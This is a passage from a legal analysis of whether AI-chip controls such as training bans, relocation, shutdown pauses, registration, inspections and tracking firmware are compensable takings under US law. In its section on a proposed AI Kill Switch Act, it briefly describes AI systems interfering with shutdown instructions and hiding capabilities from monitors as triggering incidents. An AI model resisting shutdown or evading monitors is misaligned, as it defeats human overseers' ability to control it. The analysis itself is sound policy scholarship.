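*Andrus* also helps the government justify a rule that covers harmless owners. Nobody could reliably tell an old feather from a new one, so Congress feared that a legal trade in old artifacts would hide a trade in newly killed eagles. The traders suggested documents and appraisals instead, but the Court left the choice of method to Congress. An agency could similarly argue that inspectors can't easily tell a harmless training run from a dangerous one, so a rule must stop both.

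The decision gives less support to forced relocation. The Court noted that the traders did not have to surrender their artifacts and that the rules imposed no "physical invasion or restraint" on the artifacts. An order to send servers to someone else's building is a physical restraint on almost any reading.

### How much of the value is gone

Courts usually express the economic impact as a fraction:

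loss fraction = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

The loss generally has to be large, but no fixed fraction settles a case. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles closed a brickyard whose land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else, and the Supreme Court required no payment. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit found that a loss of 18 percent was not a taking, and it repeated a trial court's remark that no court seemed to have found a regulatory taking where the loss was below 50 percent. The Federal Circuit's precedents would apply to the 64-chip owner's claim against the United States.

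The result depends heavily on which property goes into the calculation. *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) is the leading case on this "denominator problem". Four siblings owned two adjoining riverside lots, E and F, each with less than an acre of buildable land. Local rules barred them from selling or developing the lots separately, so they couldn't sell Lot E to pay for moving the cabin on Lot F.

The appraisals in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, show how much it mattered whether the two lots counted as one property. As separate building sites, the lots would have been worth $771,000 together. Under the rules they were worth $698,300, a loss of 9 percent. But if Lot F alone was worth $373,000, Lot E accounted for the other $398,000. The owners' appraiser valued Lot E at only $40,000 if nobody could build on it, a loss of 90 percent. The Court treated the lots as one property and found no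 taking.

The majority asked what a reasonable owner would regard as one property. It considered how the law already divided the land, what the land was physically like and whether the restricted part made the rest more valuable. For chips, these considerations favor treating the whole cluster as one property. Each chip has its own serial number and can be sold separately, but eight of them share a server, the servers share a network, and together they can do work that unconnected chips can't.

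The government might prefer a larger denominator that includes the building, or even the company's other assets. New York's highest court had counted some income from Penn Central's nearby hotels and offices against its claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court looked only at the city block designated as the landmark site. In *Lucas*, Scalia called the New York court's approach extreme and unsupportable. In *Murr*, the Court also warned against letting a state combine scattered holdings by statute and then measure the owner's loss against the total. So the draft treaty's definition of a "covered chip cluster" shouldn't determine the denominator.

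The table gives loss fractions for the 64-chip owner under three orders. It assumes the chips are worth $2 million and the firm also owns a server room with power and cooling worth $500,000. The first order allows only inference, which means running already trained models, and lowers the price of each chip by a fifth. The second forces the firm to relocate the chips, which costs $400,000 in moving expenses and extra hosting fees over their remaining life and makes the server room worthless. The third permanently switches off 16 of the chips and bars their sale. These are illustrative round numbers, not market estimates.

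| Order | One affected chip | The 64-chip cluster | Cluster and server room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Relocation with remote access | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| 16 chips switched off permanently | 100% | 25% | 20% |

Whether the loss is measured against a single chip or the whole cluster matters a great deal if the order idles only some chips, but not if it burdens every chip equally. Including the server room makes the loss from an inference-only rule a smaller share of the property's value, but it increases the loss from relocation, because relocation ruins the room too. An owner facing relocation might therefore want the larger denominator that governments usually ask for.

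With the cluster as the denominator, all three losses are well under half its value, and the firm would probably lose on this factor. An inference-only rule would cost the firm 50 percent only if the price of an H100 fell from $31,000 to $15,500. That could happen if a national ban on training pushed every training cluster into the inference market at once. But a scheme that also stopped the production of new chips might raise the price of old ones that still had a permitted use, leaving the owner with no loss to claim.

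The fraction also favors small owners, even when they lose far less money. A company that has to idle 10,000 of its 100,000 chips loses about $310 million, but only 10 percent of its cluster. If the smaller firm has to idle 40 of its 64 chips, it loses only $1.24 million but has the stronger claim, because that is 63 percent of its cluster.

An owner's loss can exceed the drop in the chips' market value. Suppose a hospital's contract with the imaging start-up forbids moving patient scans out of the start-up's building. Relocated chips would be nearly useless for that work, even if another buyer would pay almost full price for them. The start-up could argue that, under *Penn Central*, courts consider the impact "on the claimant." The government would answer that the start-up can sell the chips and that its real loss is the contract. Courts have often been unsympathetic to claims for lost business,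 as in *Andrus*.

### What a buyer could expect in 2024

An owner's expectations must be reasonable, and courts judge them mainly by the circumstances at the time of purchase. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to the expectations of a company in an industry that had long attracted public concern and heavy regulation. In *Appolo Fuels v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit asked whether the owner worked in a highly regulated industry, whether it knew when it bought the property about the problem the new rule addressed, and whether it could have anticipated such a rule.

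The government would start with export controls, which have covered advanced AI chips since 2022. The newest example is the Commerce Department's interim final rule of November 16, 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the rule restricts exports, reexports and transfers to data centers in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and gives companies with pending sales 90 days to get them. A government lawyer could argue that anyone who buys such chips knows the state treats them almost like weapons.

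That would be a fair point against someone who buys chips in 2027, but a rule from November 2026 can't have influenced a purchase in 2024. The older controls could have, but they covered chips leaving the country or passing into foreign hands. American companies could use their chips at home with few restrictions. The closest thing to a domestic rule was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A firm with 64 chips could reasonably have concluded that the government was not interested in clusters of its size.

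The second question in *Appolo Fuels* is harder for the firm. By 2024, researchers were proposing to govern AI through computing power, in papers such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The government could argue that a buyer who followed the field knew about the problem. But people propose far more rules than legislatures adopt, and if proposals alone defeated expectations, hardly anyone in a new industry would have any. The better reading is that a 2024 buyer should have expected some limits on very large training runs, and perhaps reporting, but not an order to send eight servers to another building.

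Right to Compute laws give owners more protection, at least on paper. Montana passed the first in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and business members, has a similar model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*. Under the model bill, a state or local government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that courts apply to laws restricting constitutional rights. The bill also calls for states to put the law in the part of their code that deals with regulatory takings and private property.

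ALEC's text would do little for the 64-chip owner against Congress, because it covers only state and local governments and expressly leaves federal law alone. It also has no provision for compensation, so it might help an owner get a state rule struck down but wouldn't entitle anyone to payment. It protects only use for "lawful purposes," so a government could argue that training stops being lawful once a statute bans it. And a firm that bought its chips in 2024 did so before Montana's law existed. Its best argument is that such laws show people regard owning computers as an ordinary freedom.

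Justice Kennedy pointed out in his separate opinion in *Lucas* that if courts protect only reasonable expectations, and what is reasonable depends on what courts allow, then property "tends to become what courts say it is." He thought some circularity was tolerable because expectations also rest on objective rules and customs. With AI chips, the customs are only a few years old and the rules change every few months, so a judge has unusually little basis for deciding which expectations are reasonable.

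*TakeTok*, the student comment on the TikTok law, would make the inquiry more definite by having courts ask whether the government's aim has historical precedents and whether the particular business should have expected the means the government chose. The law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Protecting national security is an old aim, and import and export bans are traditional means. *TakeTok* treats a forced sale as a kind of import ban, which a foreign web company ought to expect, and so concludes that TikTok's owner would be owed nothing even if the ban destroyed the business's whole value.

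For chips, the aim would pass easily. The means would pass if the government stopped a firm from exporting its H100s, but there is much less precedent for telling an American company where in the country to keep its computers. Under the comment's approach, a domestic chip owner therefore has a better claim than TikTok. But the approach is only a proposal, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the company's takings claim for a simpler reason: TikTok's owner could still sell the business, so it had not lost everything. The Supreme Court later upheld the law without considering takings.

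### The character of the order

Under *Penn Central*, courts more readily find a taking when the government physically invades property than when it adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life to promote the common good." A ban on training fits the second description well because it would limit what every owner may do with a kind of machine.

An owner could still object that a threshold of 16 H100s puts the whole burden on a small group. Penn Central complained similarly that landmark laws apply to selected buildings rather than to every building in a district, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A threshold based on computing capacity is less selective than a list of named buildings, so the objection would probably fail here too. It would be stronger if officials singled out individual companies without a clear standard.

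Under forced relocation, the firm would lose physical possession of its servers, and someone else would decide who could enter the room. The firm would keep title and could still use the chips remotely, which is more than the raisin growers kept in *Horne*. The closest everyday comparison is probably a law requiring owners to store explosives in approved magazines, which most people would see as safety regulation.

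Much should depend on who runs the site. If the firm can choose among several licensed private data centers, negotiate a contract and move again later, the order looks like a rule about where the servers are kept. If an agency assigns the servers to its own facility and bars the firm's engineers from touching them, the firm can plausibly argue that the government has seized them and left the owner only remote access. A court that accepted this argument would find a physical taking, and the 20 percent loss in the table would then affect only how much the government owed. Scher and colleagues allow for either arrangement, so a drafter who wanted to limit claims would choose the private sites.

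### Pauses and short-lived property

A government might order chip owners to stop using their chips for a few months while it sets up an inspection system. Courts would judge such a pause under two Supreme Court decisions about land.

*First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) arose after a flood destroyed a church's campground and the county banned rebuilding. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes property, the government owes compensation for the time the regulation was in force, even if it later repeals it. The Court didn't decide whether the ban was a taking, and a California court later found that it wasn't.

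The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned temporary bans, totaling 32 months, on building near Lake Tahoe while the agency prepared a land-use plan. The owners argued that the total-loss rule applied because they had lost all use of their land for that time. By six votes to three, the Court refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property that the agency had taken. Courts would normally assess temporary bans under the *Penn Central* test. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) called the decision a major blow to property rights advocates.

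Some of the Court's reasoning applies well to chips. It worried that without a moratorium, owners would rush to build before the new plan could stop them. AI developers might similarly rush to finish large training runs before inspectors arrived. The government would also cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), in which the Court held that the wartime closure of gold mines was not a taking.

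But the Court also reasoned that land regains its value once a ban ends. That is far less true of a chip, which loses much of its value within a few years whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a piece of land earns a steady rent forever and its owner discounts future income at 5 percent a year. Losing the first 32 months of rent costs the owner about 12 percent of the land's value. If a chip has three years of useful work left, spread evenly, a 32-month shutdown eliminates 32 of the remaining 36 months, or 89 percent of that work.

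The government could argue that the loss should be measured against the chip's whole life, so that if the chip lasts five years, 32 months is only 53 percent. *CCA Associates* gives this argument some support. In that case, Congress had temporarily kept apartment owners from leaving a housing program, and the court compared their lost income with the value of the whole property, not just with the income from the restricted years. But the loss is measured against the property's value just before the rule, which doesn't include income the owner had already earned, so the 89 percent figure seems closer to correct.

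Chief Justice Rehnquist's dissent in the Lake Tahoe case (Rehnquist 2002, *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*) accepted that ordinary planning delays need not be takings, because existing principles of property law already allow for them. People who buy land expect to wait for permits, but nobody who bought a server in 2024 expected to wait for permission to turn it on. The dissent isn't law, but the same point would support an owner's argument about expectations under *Penn Central*.

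A restriction's length therefore matters more for chips than for land. A 30-day shutdown would take away less than 3 percent of the hypothetical chip's remaining work, and a claim would almost certainly fail. The Lake Tahoe majority suggested that courts might be especially skeptical of building bans lasting more than a year. A year is a third of the chip's remaining life, so courts should probably become skeptical of chip shutdowns sooner. The draft treaty's power-off rule has no fixed time limit, so an owner might not know for months whether it had suffered a brief interruption or lost nearly everything. *First English* at least means that switching the chips back on would not end a valid claim.

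### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9917, would require developers to keep the means to shut down their AI systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security issue an order after a "covered incident." Such incidents include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding capabilities from monitors, or acting in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage. The secretary could make the company stop running the system, cut off users or shut it down completely, as long as the response was proportionate to the incident.

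The company would have to comply while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and a request unanswered after five days would count as denied. It would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill doesn't provide for compensation or limit how long an order may last. Companies could still win compensation under the Takings Clause, which applies whether or not a statute mentions it, but Congress would not have set aside money or provided a quick way to settle claims. The missing time limit may matter more, because a court would be considering very different losses if an order lasted two years rather than a week.

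The bill threatens chip owners less than its name suggests. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The 64-chip owner is far below both thresholds, although the secretary would have to review these definitions every year and could change them. An order would also apply to an AI system, not to the chips running it. A company that had to shut down one model could generally use the same chips for another, so its hardware would lose little value.

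The company's real loss would be the model. The company might argue that a permanent shutdown destroyed the model's entire value, but it would first have to show what property right it held in the model and why the total-loss rule should cover something that isn't land. A judge weighing the character of the government's action is also unlikely to be sympathetic just after the company's system has killed people or resisted shutdown.

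### What the data-center suits add

The most active property disputes about AI in 2026 are over buildings. Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, and the side that wanted tighter limits won all but one, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by Giella (2026) in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. Developers have responded with lawsuits.

Most of the suits that reporters have described so far seek mainly to remove the restriction rather than to win compensation. Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes a suit by the developer DC Blox against Nashville's moratorium, based on due process and equal protection. Another developer has sued Wixom, Michigan, to invalidate its moratorium. For a company that wants to build, a payment years later is a poor substitute for a data center. Chip owners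 might make the same choice, especially if they need the chips more than the money.

Courts have decided few of these questions. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming. The developer may file again. Someone who owns a chip outright would avoid that problem, but a company that leases chips or holds a contract for future computing time might not.

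The strongest lawsuit may be the one in Trenton, Ohio. The city approved a 250-megawatt data center by the real estate company Prologis, and in November 2026 voters banned new data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis says it had already spent more than $42 million. It argues that Ohio law gives a developer a vested right to finish a project once it has received valid permits and spent substantial sums relying on them. Giella also describes a case from Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where planners approved a data center under the old zoning rules because the developer had applied before the rules changed.

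Vested rights usually depend on a permit. Trenton told Prologis in writing that its project was lawful, but nobody needed a permit to buy H100s for domestic use in 2024. The 64-chip owner therefore has no official approval to rely on, and the government never promised that it could keep using the chips in the same way. Chip owners will still find the idea of vested rights attractive, and their position is better in one way, because the 64-chip owner has finished its purchase while Prologis is still building.

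Arizona's Proposition 207, which voters passed in 2006, generally requires the state and its local governments to pay landowners when a new land-use law reduces the value of their property, even if the loss would be too small to count under *Penn Central*. The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* describes it as a financial obstacle to restricting data centers there. An inference-only rule that lowered property values by 20 percent would be expensive under such a standard. But the measure protects only land and buildings, has exceptions for health and safety rules, and doesn't bind Congress. The owner of a data center in Phoenix might have a claim if the state limited how the building could be used, but the measure wouldn't compensate the owner for the chips inside.

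## Registration, inspection and tracking devices

A rule can take property even if it leaves every chip running at full speed. A scheme described as "registration" may require owners to file facts about their chips, reveal business secrets, let inspectors in, and attach hardware or software to their machines. Having to file facts almost never entitles an owner to compensation, but having to let inspectors in or attach hardware or software to a server can be a per se taking, even if the owner loses very little money.

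### A duty to file facts

A duty only to register chips leaves the owner with the chips and full use of them. The firm with 64 H100s would report an address, a count and a model number and keep them up to date. Governments already make people register cars and aircraft, and courts treat the paperwork as an ordinary burden of regulation. The agency could probably also charge a registration fee. In *United States v. Sperry* (1989), the Supreme Court let the government deduct up to 1.5 percent from awards that American companies won against Iran, as a reasonable fee for the tribunal that heard their claims.

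The harder case is a statute that makes owners forfeit any chip they fail to register within 120 days. Two decisions about mineral rights favor the government. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), an Indiana law ended mineral rights that nobody had used for 20 years unless the owner filed a short statement, and it gave existing owners two years to file. The Supreme Court found no taking because the owners' neglect had caused the loss. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a family lost valuable gravel-mining claims because it filed an annual notice on December 31 and the statute required filing before that date. The Court again found no taking because the family could have kept its claims by following a reasonable rule.

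This reasoning works only if registering lets owners keep what they have. A register that closed before most owners had heard of it would amount to a ban. Under the draft treaty, a small owner who registers would then have to relocate its servers, so a court would have to judge the relocation separately.

The government could also defend forfeiture as a punishment. It generally doesn't have to pay for property that it lawfully acquires through a power other than eminent domain, as the Court held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). The owner's better argument would then be that the forfeiture is an excessive fine, which the Eighth Amendment prohibits. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawful cash without reporting it, and the government sought the full amount. Five justices held that forfeiting all of it would be grossly disproportionate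 to a reporting offense. A firm that lost $2 million worth of lawful chips over a missed form could make the same argument, though a firm that hid its chips to train a prohibited model would have a weaker case.

### When information is property

Besides the chips' address, inspectors would want to know about interconnects, the links that join chips into a network, because these largely determine whether the chips can train a big model together. Some companies treat interconnect designs as trade secrets.

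*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main authority. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and had to give the data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell the products. The agency could use the data when considering competitors' products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets in the data were property, but that whether the agency had taken them depended on when Monsanto had submitted them.

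From October 1972 through September 1978, the statute let companies mark data as secret and guaranteed its protection, so using or publishing that data could be a taking. Before that period, there was no such guarantee. After it, companies had notice under the statute that the agency might disclose their data, and those that submitted data anyway received permission to sell their products in return.

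Musser suggests that regulators who require companies to submit information in exchange for a license should avoid promising secrecy. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether this is enough, because a license that requires a company to give up its property may itself be unconstitutional. This approach would help regulators even less against the 64-chip owner, which designed its network in 2024 and expected ordinary trade-secret law to protect anything valuable in the design. In exchange for registering, the firm would get only permission to continue, not a new right. Regulators would be unwise to rely on that exchange, because *Horne* treated *Monsanto* as a case about a special benefit.

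Tobacco companies won a similar dispute in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to disclose the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them. The First Circuit struck the law down, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication destroyed a secret's entire value and was therefore a per se taking. The other would have applied the total-loss rule only to land but thought the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Massachusetts had provided no way to pay the companies, whereas the pesticide statute in *Monsanto* had an arbitration system.

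### xAI's suit against California

xAI's suit now tests these precedents on an AI law, California's AB 2013. The summary of training data that the law requires must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted work. xAI argues that this is a per se taking because it appropriates the company's right to keep others from having confidential information, as PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* explains.

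California's AI training data transparency law (AB2013) covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the state passed it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that this retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim, because a company can't plan around a disclosure rule that doesn't exist yet. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries of their training data. If California accepts those, xAI will have to show why its own summary would reveal something valuable.

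On March 4, a judge refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data, which xAI is challenging partly as a taking. The judge accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading." According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse the order, and the court had published no decision by November 28. Even a win for xAI might settle little about takings, because the company also argues that the law violates free speech and is too vague.

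A chip owner would have to be more specific than xAI was. The table shows how strong a takings claim would likely be for three kinds of register entry.

| Entry | Officials keep it confidential | Officials publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Very weak | Weak for a large data center that anyone can see; somewhat better for a hidden site |
| Number of chips | Very weak | Moderate if the count reveals a company's costs or plans |
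| Interconnects | Weak, unless officials share the design with a competitor | Strong if the design is original and the company has kept it secret |

The 64-chip owner has eight standard servers, probably connected in a standard way, so it would struggle to identify any secret. A large developer with a custom network could lose much more. Confidentiality removes most of the problem, but under *Monsanto*, officials can also take a secret by using it to help a competitor. A treaty complicates this because the inspectors may include officials from a competitor's country. An American developer would reasonably see little difference between showing them its network design and publishing it.

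California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, offers a simple way to reduce the risk of disclosing trade secrets. According to Sokhansanj, the law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and requires the state to leave them out of its public reports. A chip register could similarly publish regional totals and keep network designs confidential.

### Inspectors in the server room

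California once let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a per se taking, because the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people off their land and given it to the organizers. The Court found a taking even though the organizers were absent most of the time. The draft treaty allows inspectors to live at a data center, where they would be present for far longer than the organizers were on the farms.

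Chief Justice Roberts, again writing for the Court, tried to keep the ruling from affecting ordinary government inspections. He explained that an isolated entry without any continuing right of access is at most a trespass, so an official who enters the wrong server room by mistake has not taken property. A one-time count of chips is harder to classify, because it happens only once but a statute would authorize it.

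Entry by officials is also not a taking when long-standing limits on ownership already allow it, for example to stop a nuisance or make a lawful arrest. This would help the government if it suspected a particular firm of a crime, but not if it wanted a right to monitor every cluster routinely. Searches raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches even if the government pays compensation.

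Roberts also wrote that the government may require access as a condition of a permit, license or registration. His examples included inspections of pesticide makers, drug factories and nuclear materials. A chip agency would rely mainly on this exception and find the comparison with nuclear materials especially useful.

The owner would reply that permission to keep using its own computers isn't a benefit, citing *Horne*, where the Court refused to treat selling raisins as one. The two opinions are hard to reconcile, since making drugs is no more a government benefit than growing raisins. The best explanation is probably that drugs and nuclear materials are dangerous and people have long accepted inspections of them. If so, much of the case would depend on how dangerous the court thought AI chips were. A license with occasional inspections would probably survive if Congress had documented a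 serious risk, but stationing an inspector permanently beside eight servers would be harder to defend.

Owners who win on this point may receive little money, because the government would have taken a right to enter, and the market value of letting one person stand in a server room is small.

### What a permit may demand

The Court developed its rules for permit conditions in disputes over building. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace its beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on the condition that the family let the public walk across its beach. The commission's main concern was that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but letting people walk along the beach behind the house would not restore that view. The Court held that a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that justifies requiring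 a permit.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much the government can demand. An Oregon city would let a plumbing-supply store expand only if its owner gave up land for drainage and a bicycle path. The Court required "rough proportionality" between what the owner gives up and the effects of the project. If a condition satisfies both rules, the government owes nothing for it.

Congress could not avoid these limits by writing the conditions into a statute. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), a landowner had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee before putting a manufactured home on his land. The county argued that the limits didn't apply because its legislature had set the fee for everyone. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. It did not decide whether a formula for a class of owners must be as closely tailored as a demand on one person, which matters for any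 scheme based on a number of chips.

Suppose Congress required a license to run more than 16 H100s. Inspections and tamper-proof seals would have an obvious nexus with the risk of secret training runs. Requiring owners to donate a tenth of their computing time to public research would lack that nexus, however worthwhile the research. For a firm with 64 chips, the donation would be equivalent to about six chips, worth roughly $200,000. The proportionality test would favor the firm if the agency demanded the same round-the-clock supervision there as at a site with 100,000 chips.

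*Nollan*, *Dolan* and *Sheetz* all concerned land, and the Supreme Court has not applied their two-part test to a permit for using goods. Some lower courts apply the test only to land use. But the drug and pesticide inspections in *Cedar Point* suggest that it applies more widely. This seems right, because the test exists to stop the government from using a permit to get for free what it would otherwise have to buy, and the government can do that to a server's owner as easily as to a landowner.

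### Seals, parts and firmware

Jean Loretto bought an apartment building in New York and found that a cable television company had run a cable across the roof and attached two small metal boxes. State law required landlords to allow this, and New York had set the usual payment to them at one dollar. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, no matter how small the object or how good the public purpose.

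The Court added that the case might have been different if the law had required landlords to install the equipment themselves. Landlords would then own it and could decide where to put it and how to maintain it. For that reason, states can still require smoke detectors and mailboxes. Which test applies to a chip-monitoring device could therefore depend on whether the agency supplies it or makes owners buy it, even if the device is identical.

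A government-owned camera bolted to a firm's wall is very close to the cable box in *Loretto*. A government seal glued across a server is less certain, because *Loretto* concerned a building. *Horne* protects goods as strongly as land when the government appropriates them, but it didn't address an object merely attached to them. A court could reasonably extend *Loretto* to the seal, since a seal that the owner may not remove also controls whether the owner can open the machine.

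If the firm has to buy the sensor, it has probably suffered only a regulatory cost. The *Penn Central* test would apply, and a part costing a few hundred dollars would add little to the price of a $31,000 chip. Owners may do better with arguments outside the Takings Clause. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Co. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), charter-boat operators defeated a federal rule requiring them to buy GPS trackers by showing that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers and reasoned badly.

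Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is harder to compare with a cable box because it takes up no space that an owner would notice. Nvidia also typically owns the code and licenses it to buyers, so a required update would replace one piece of Nvidia's property with another. An owner might answer that Teleprompter, which owned the cable equipment, was a private company too, and that Loretto won even though the equipment was already on the roof when she bought the building.

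The update's effect on the chip should matter more than where it is installed. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a California case about unwanted emails, is a useful comparison even though it concerned trespass rather than a taking. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. By similar reasoning, an update that only reports a chip's location would be difficult to call a physical taking. An update that slows the chip is a limit on use. If it cut the resale price by a quarter, the 64-chip owner would lose about $500,000 but would probably not win compensation under *Penn Central*.

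An update that lets officials disable the chip does little immediate harm, though it may deter buyers. The owner could argue that the government has appropriated the power to decide when the chip runs. The argument is attractive, but *Loretto* and *Cedar Point* both involved a physical presence, and a court would more likely wait until officials disabled the chip and then treat the case as a shutdown.

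Location reporting looks cheap. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that a firmware update would cost a company like Nvidia under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers to check the signals would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, even the high estimate is less than $14 a chip in the first year. But CSIS also notes that some data centers deliberately have no outside internet connection. A firm that keeps its servers offline to protect patient scans might have to redesign its security or stop using the chips, and that loss, rather than the cost of reporting, would be the basis for a compensation claim.

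### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put some of these methods into American law, but only for chips abroad. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to the House defense bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone illegally to countries such as China. The department could accept periodic on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or "ping-based" checks, which estimate a chip's location from its signals to a known server. It could also approve other methods that work well enough.

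The requirement would apply only when chips are exported or transferred. An American company that sent H100s to Malaysia in 2024 could apparently keep running them there without new equipment, but might have to add a verification method before selling them to a Malaysian buyer. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Takings claims over new exports would be weak, because nobody has an unconditional right to export advanced chips.

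Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require kill switches, demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or regulate chips in the United States. This is slightly weaker than forbidding those steps, but the department would still need some other authority to regulate the 64-chip owner.

The Act could still affect American buyers indirectly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States, and that attackers might use the security feature to disable them. If Nvidia includes the feature in domestic chips because making one product is easier, a buyer may have a complaint against Nvidia but has no takings claim.

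The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding it and other chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress might release the final text within days.

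Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, plans to propose a domestic version in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the law covered chips that firms already own, a court would have to decide whether permission to switch on one's own computer is a benefit that the government can attach conditions to.

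## Dangerous property, emergencies and war

A government that orders owners to surrender or switch off AI chips may accept that such an order would usually be a taking but argue that it owes no compensation, on any of four grounds. Harm prevention lets the government stop people from using property in ways that injure others. Public necessity covers destroying property in an immediate emergency, as when firefighters pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. The war-loss ground covers military destruction and wartime controls on business. Forfeiture lets the government take property linked to an offense. Government lawyers tend to group all four under the police power, but each depends on different facts. Only harm prevention is likely to help the government much against someone who bought chips lawfully and broke no rules.

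### A brewery and some cedar trees

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, three years before the state's voters banned making and selling alcoholic drinks. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation. The Court reasoned that banning a use the legislature has validly found harmful to health, morals or safety does not take the property, because the owner keeps it and may use it for any lawful purpose.

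*Mugler* fits a ban on large training runs well, but not a surrender order, which leaves the owner nothing to put to lawful use. The opinion distinguishes closing down a nuisance from a case in which "unoffending property is taken away from an innocent owner." The 64-chip owner would describe an order to hand over servers running medical-imaging models in those terms.

*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) helps the government more, because the state ordered the property destroyed. Red cedars can carry cedar rust, a fungus that barely affects them but ruins nearby apple trees. Virginia let its state entomologist order owners to cut down cedars within two miles of an orchard, and he ordered the plaintiffs to cut down many ornamental trees. A state court allowed them $100 for removal and let them keep the wood, but they got nothing for the standing trees or the lower value of their land. The U.S. Supreme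 Court upheld the order, reasoning that a state forced to choose between two kinds of property may sacrifice the one that matters less to the public. It saw no need to decide whether the cedars were a nuisance under common law.

The cedar owners had done nothing wrong, and their trees would have been harmless anywhere else. The Virginia law also covered trees that might spread the disease, not only those that had. These facts give a lawyer defending a chip program a very strong starting point.

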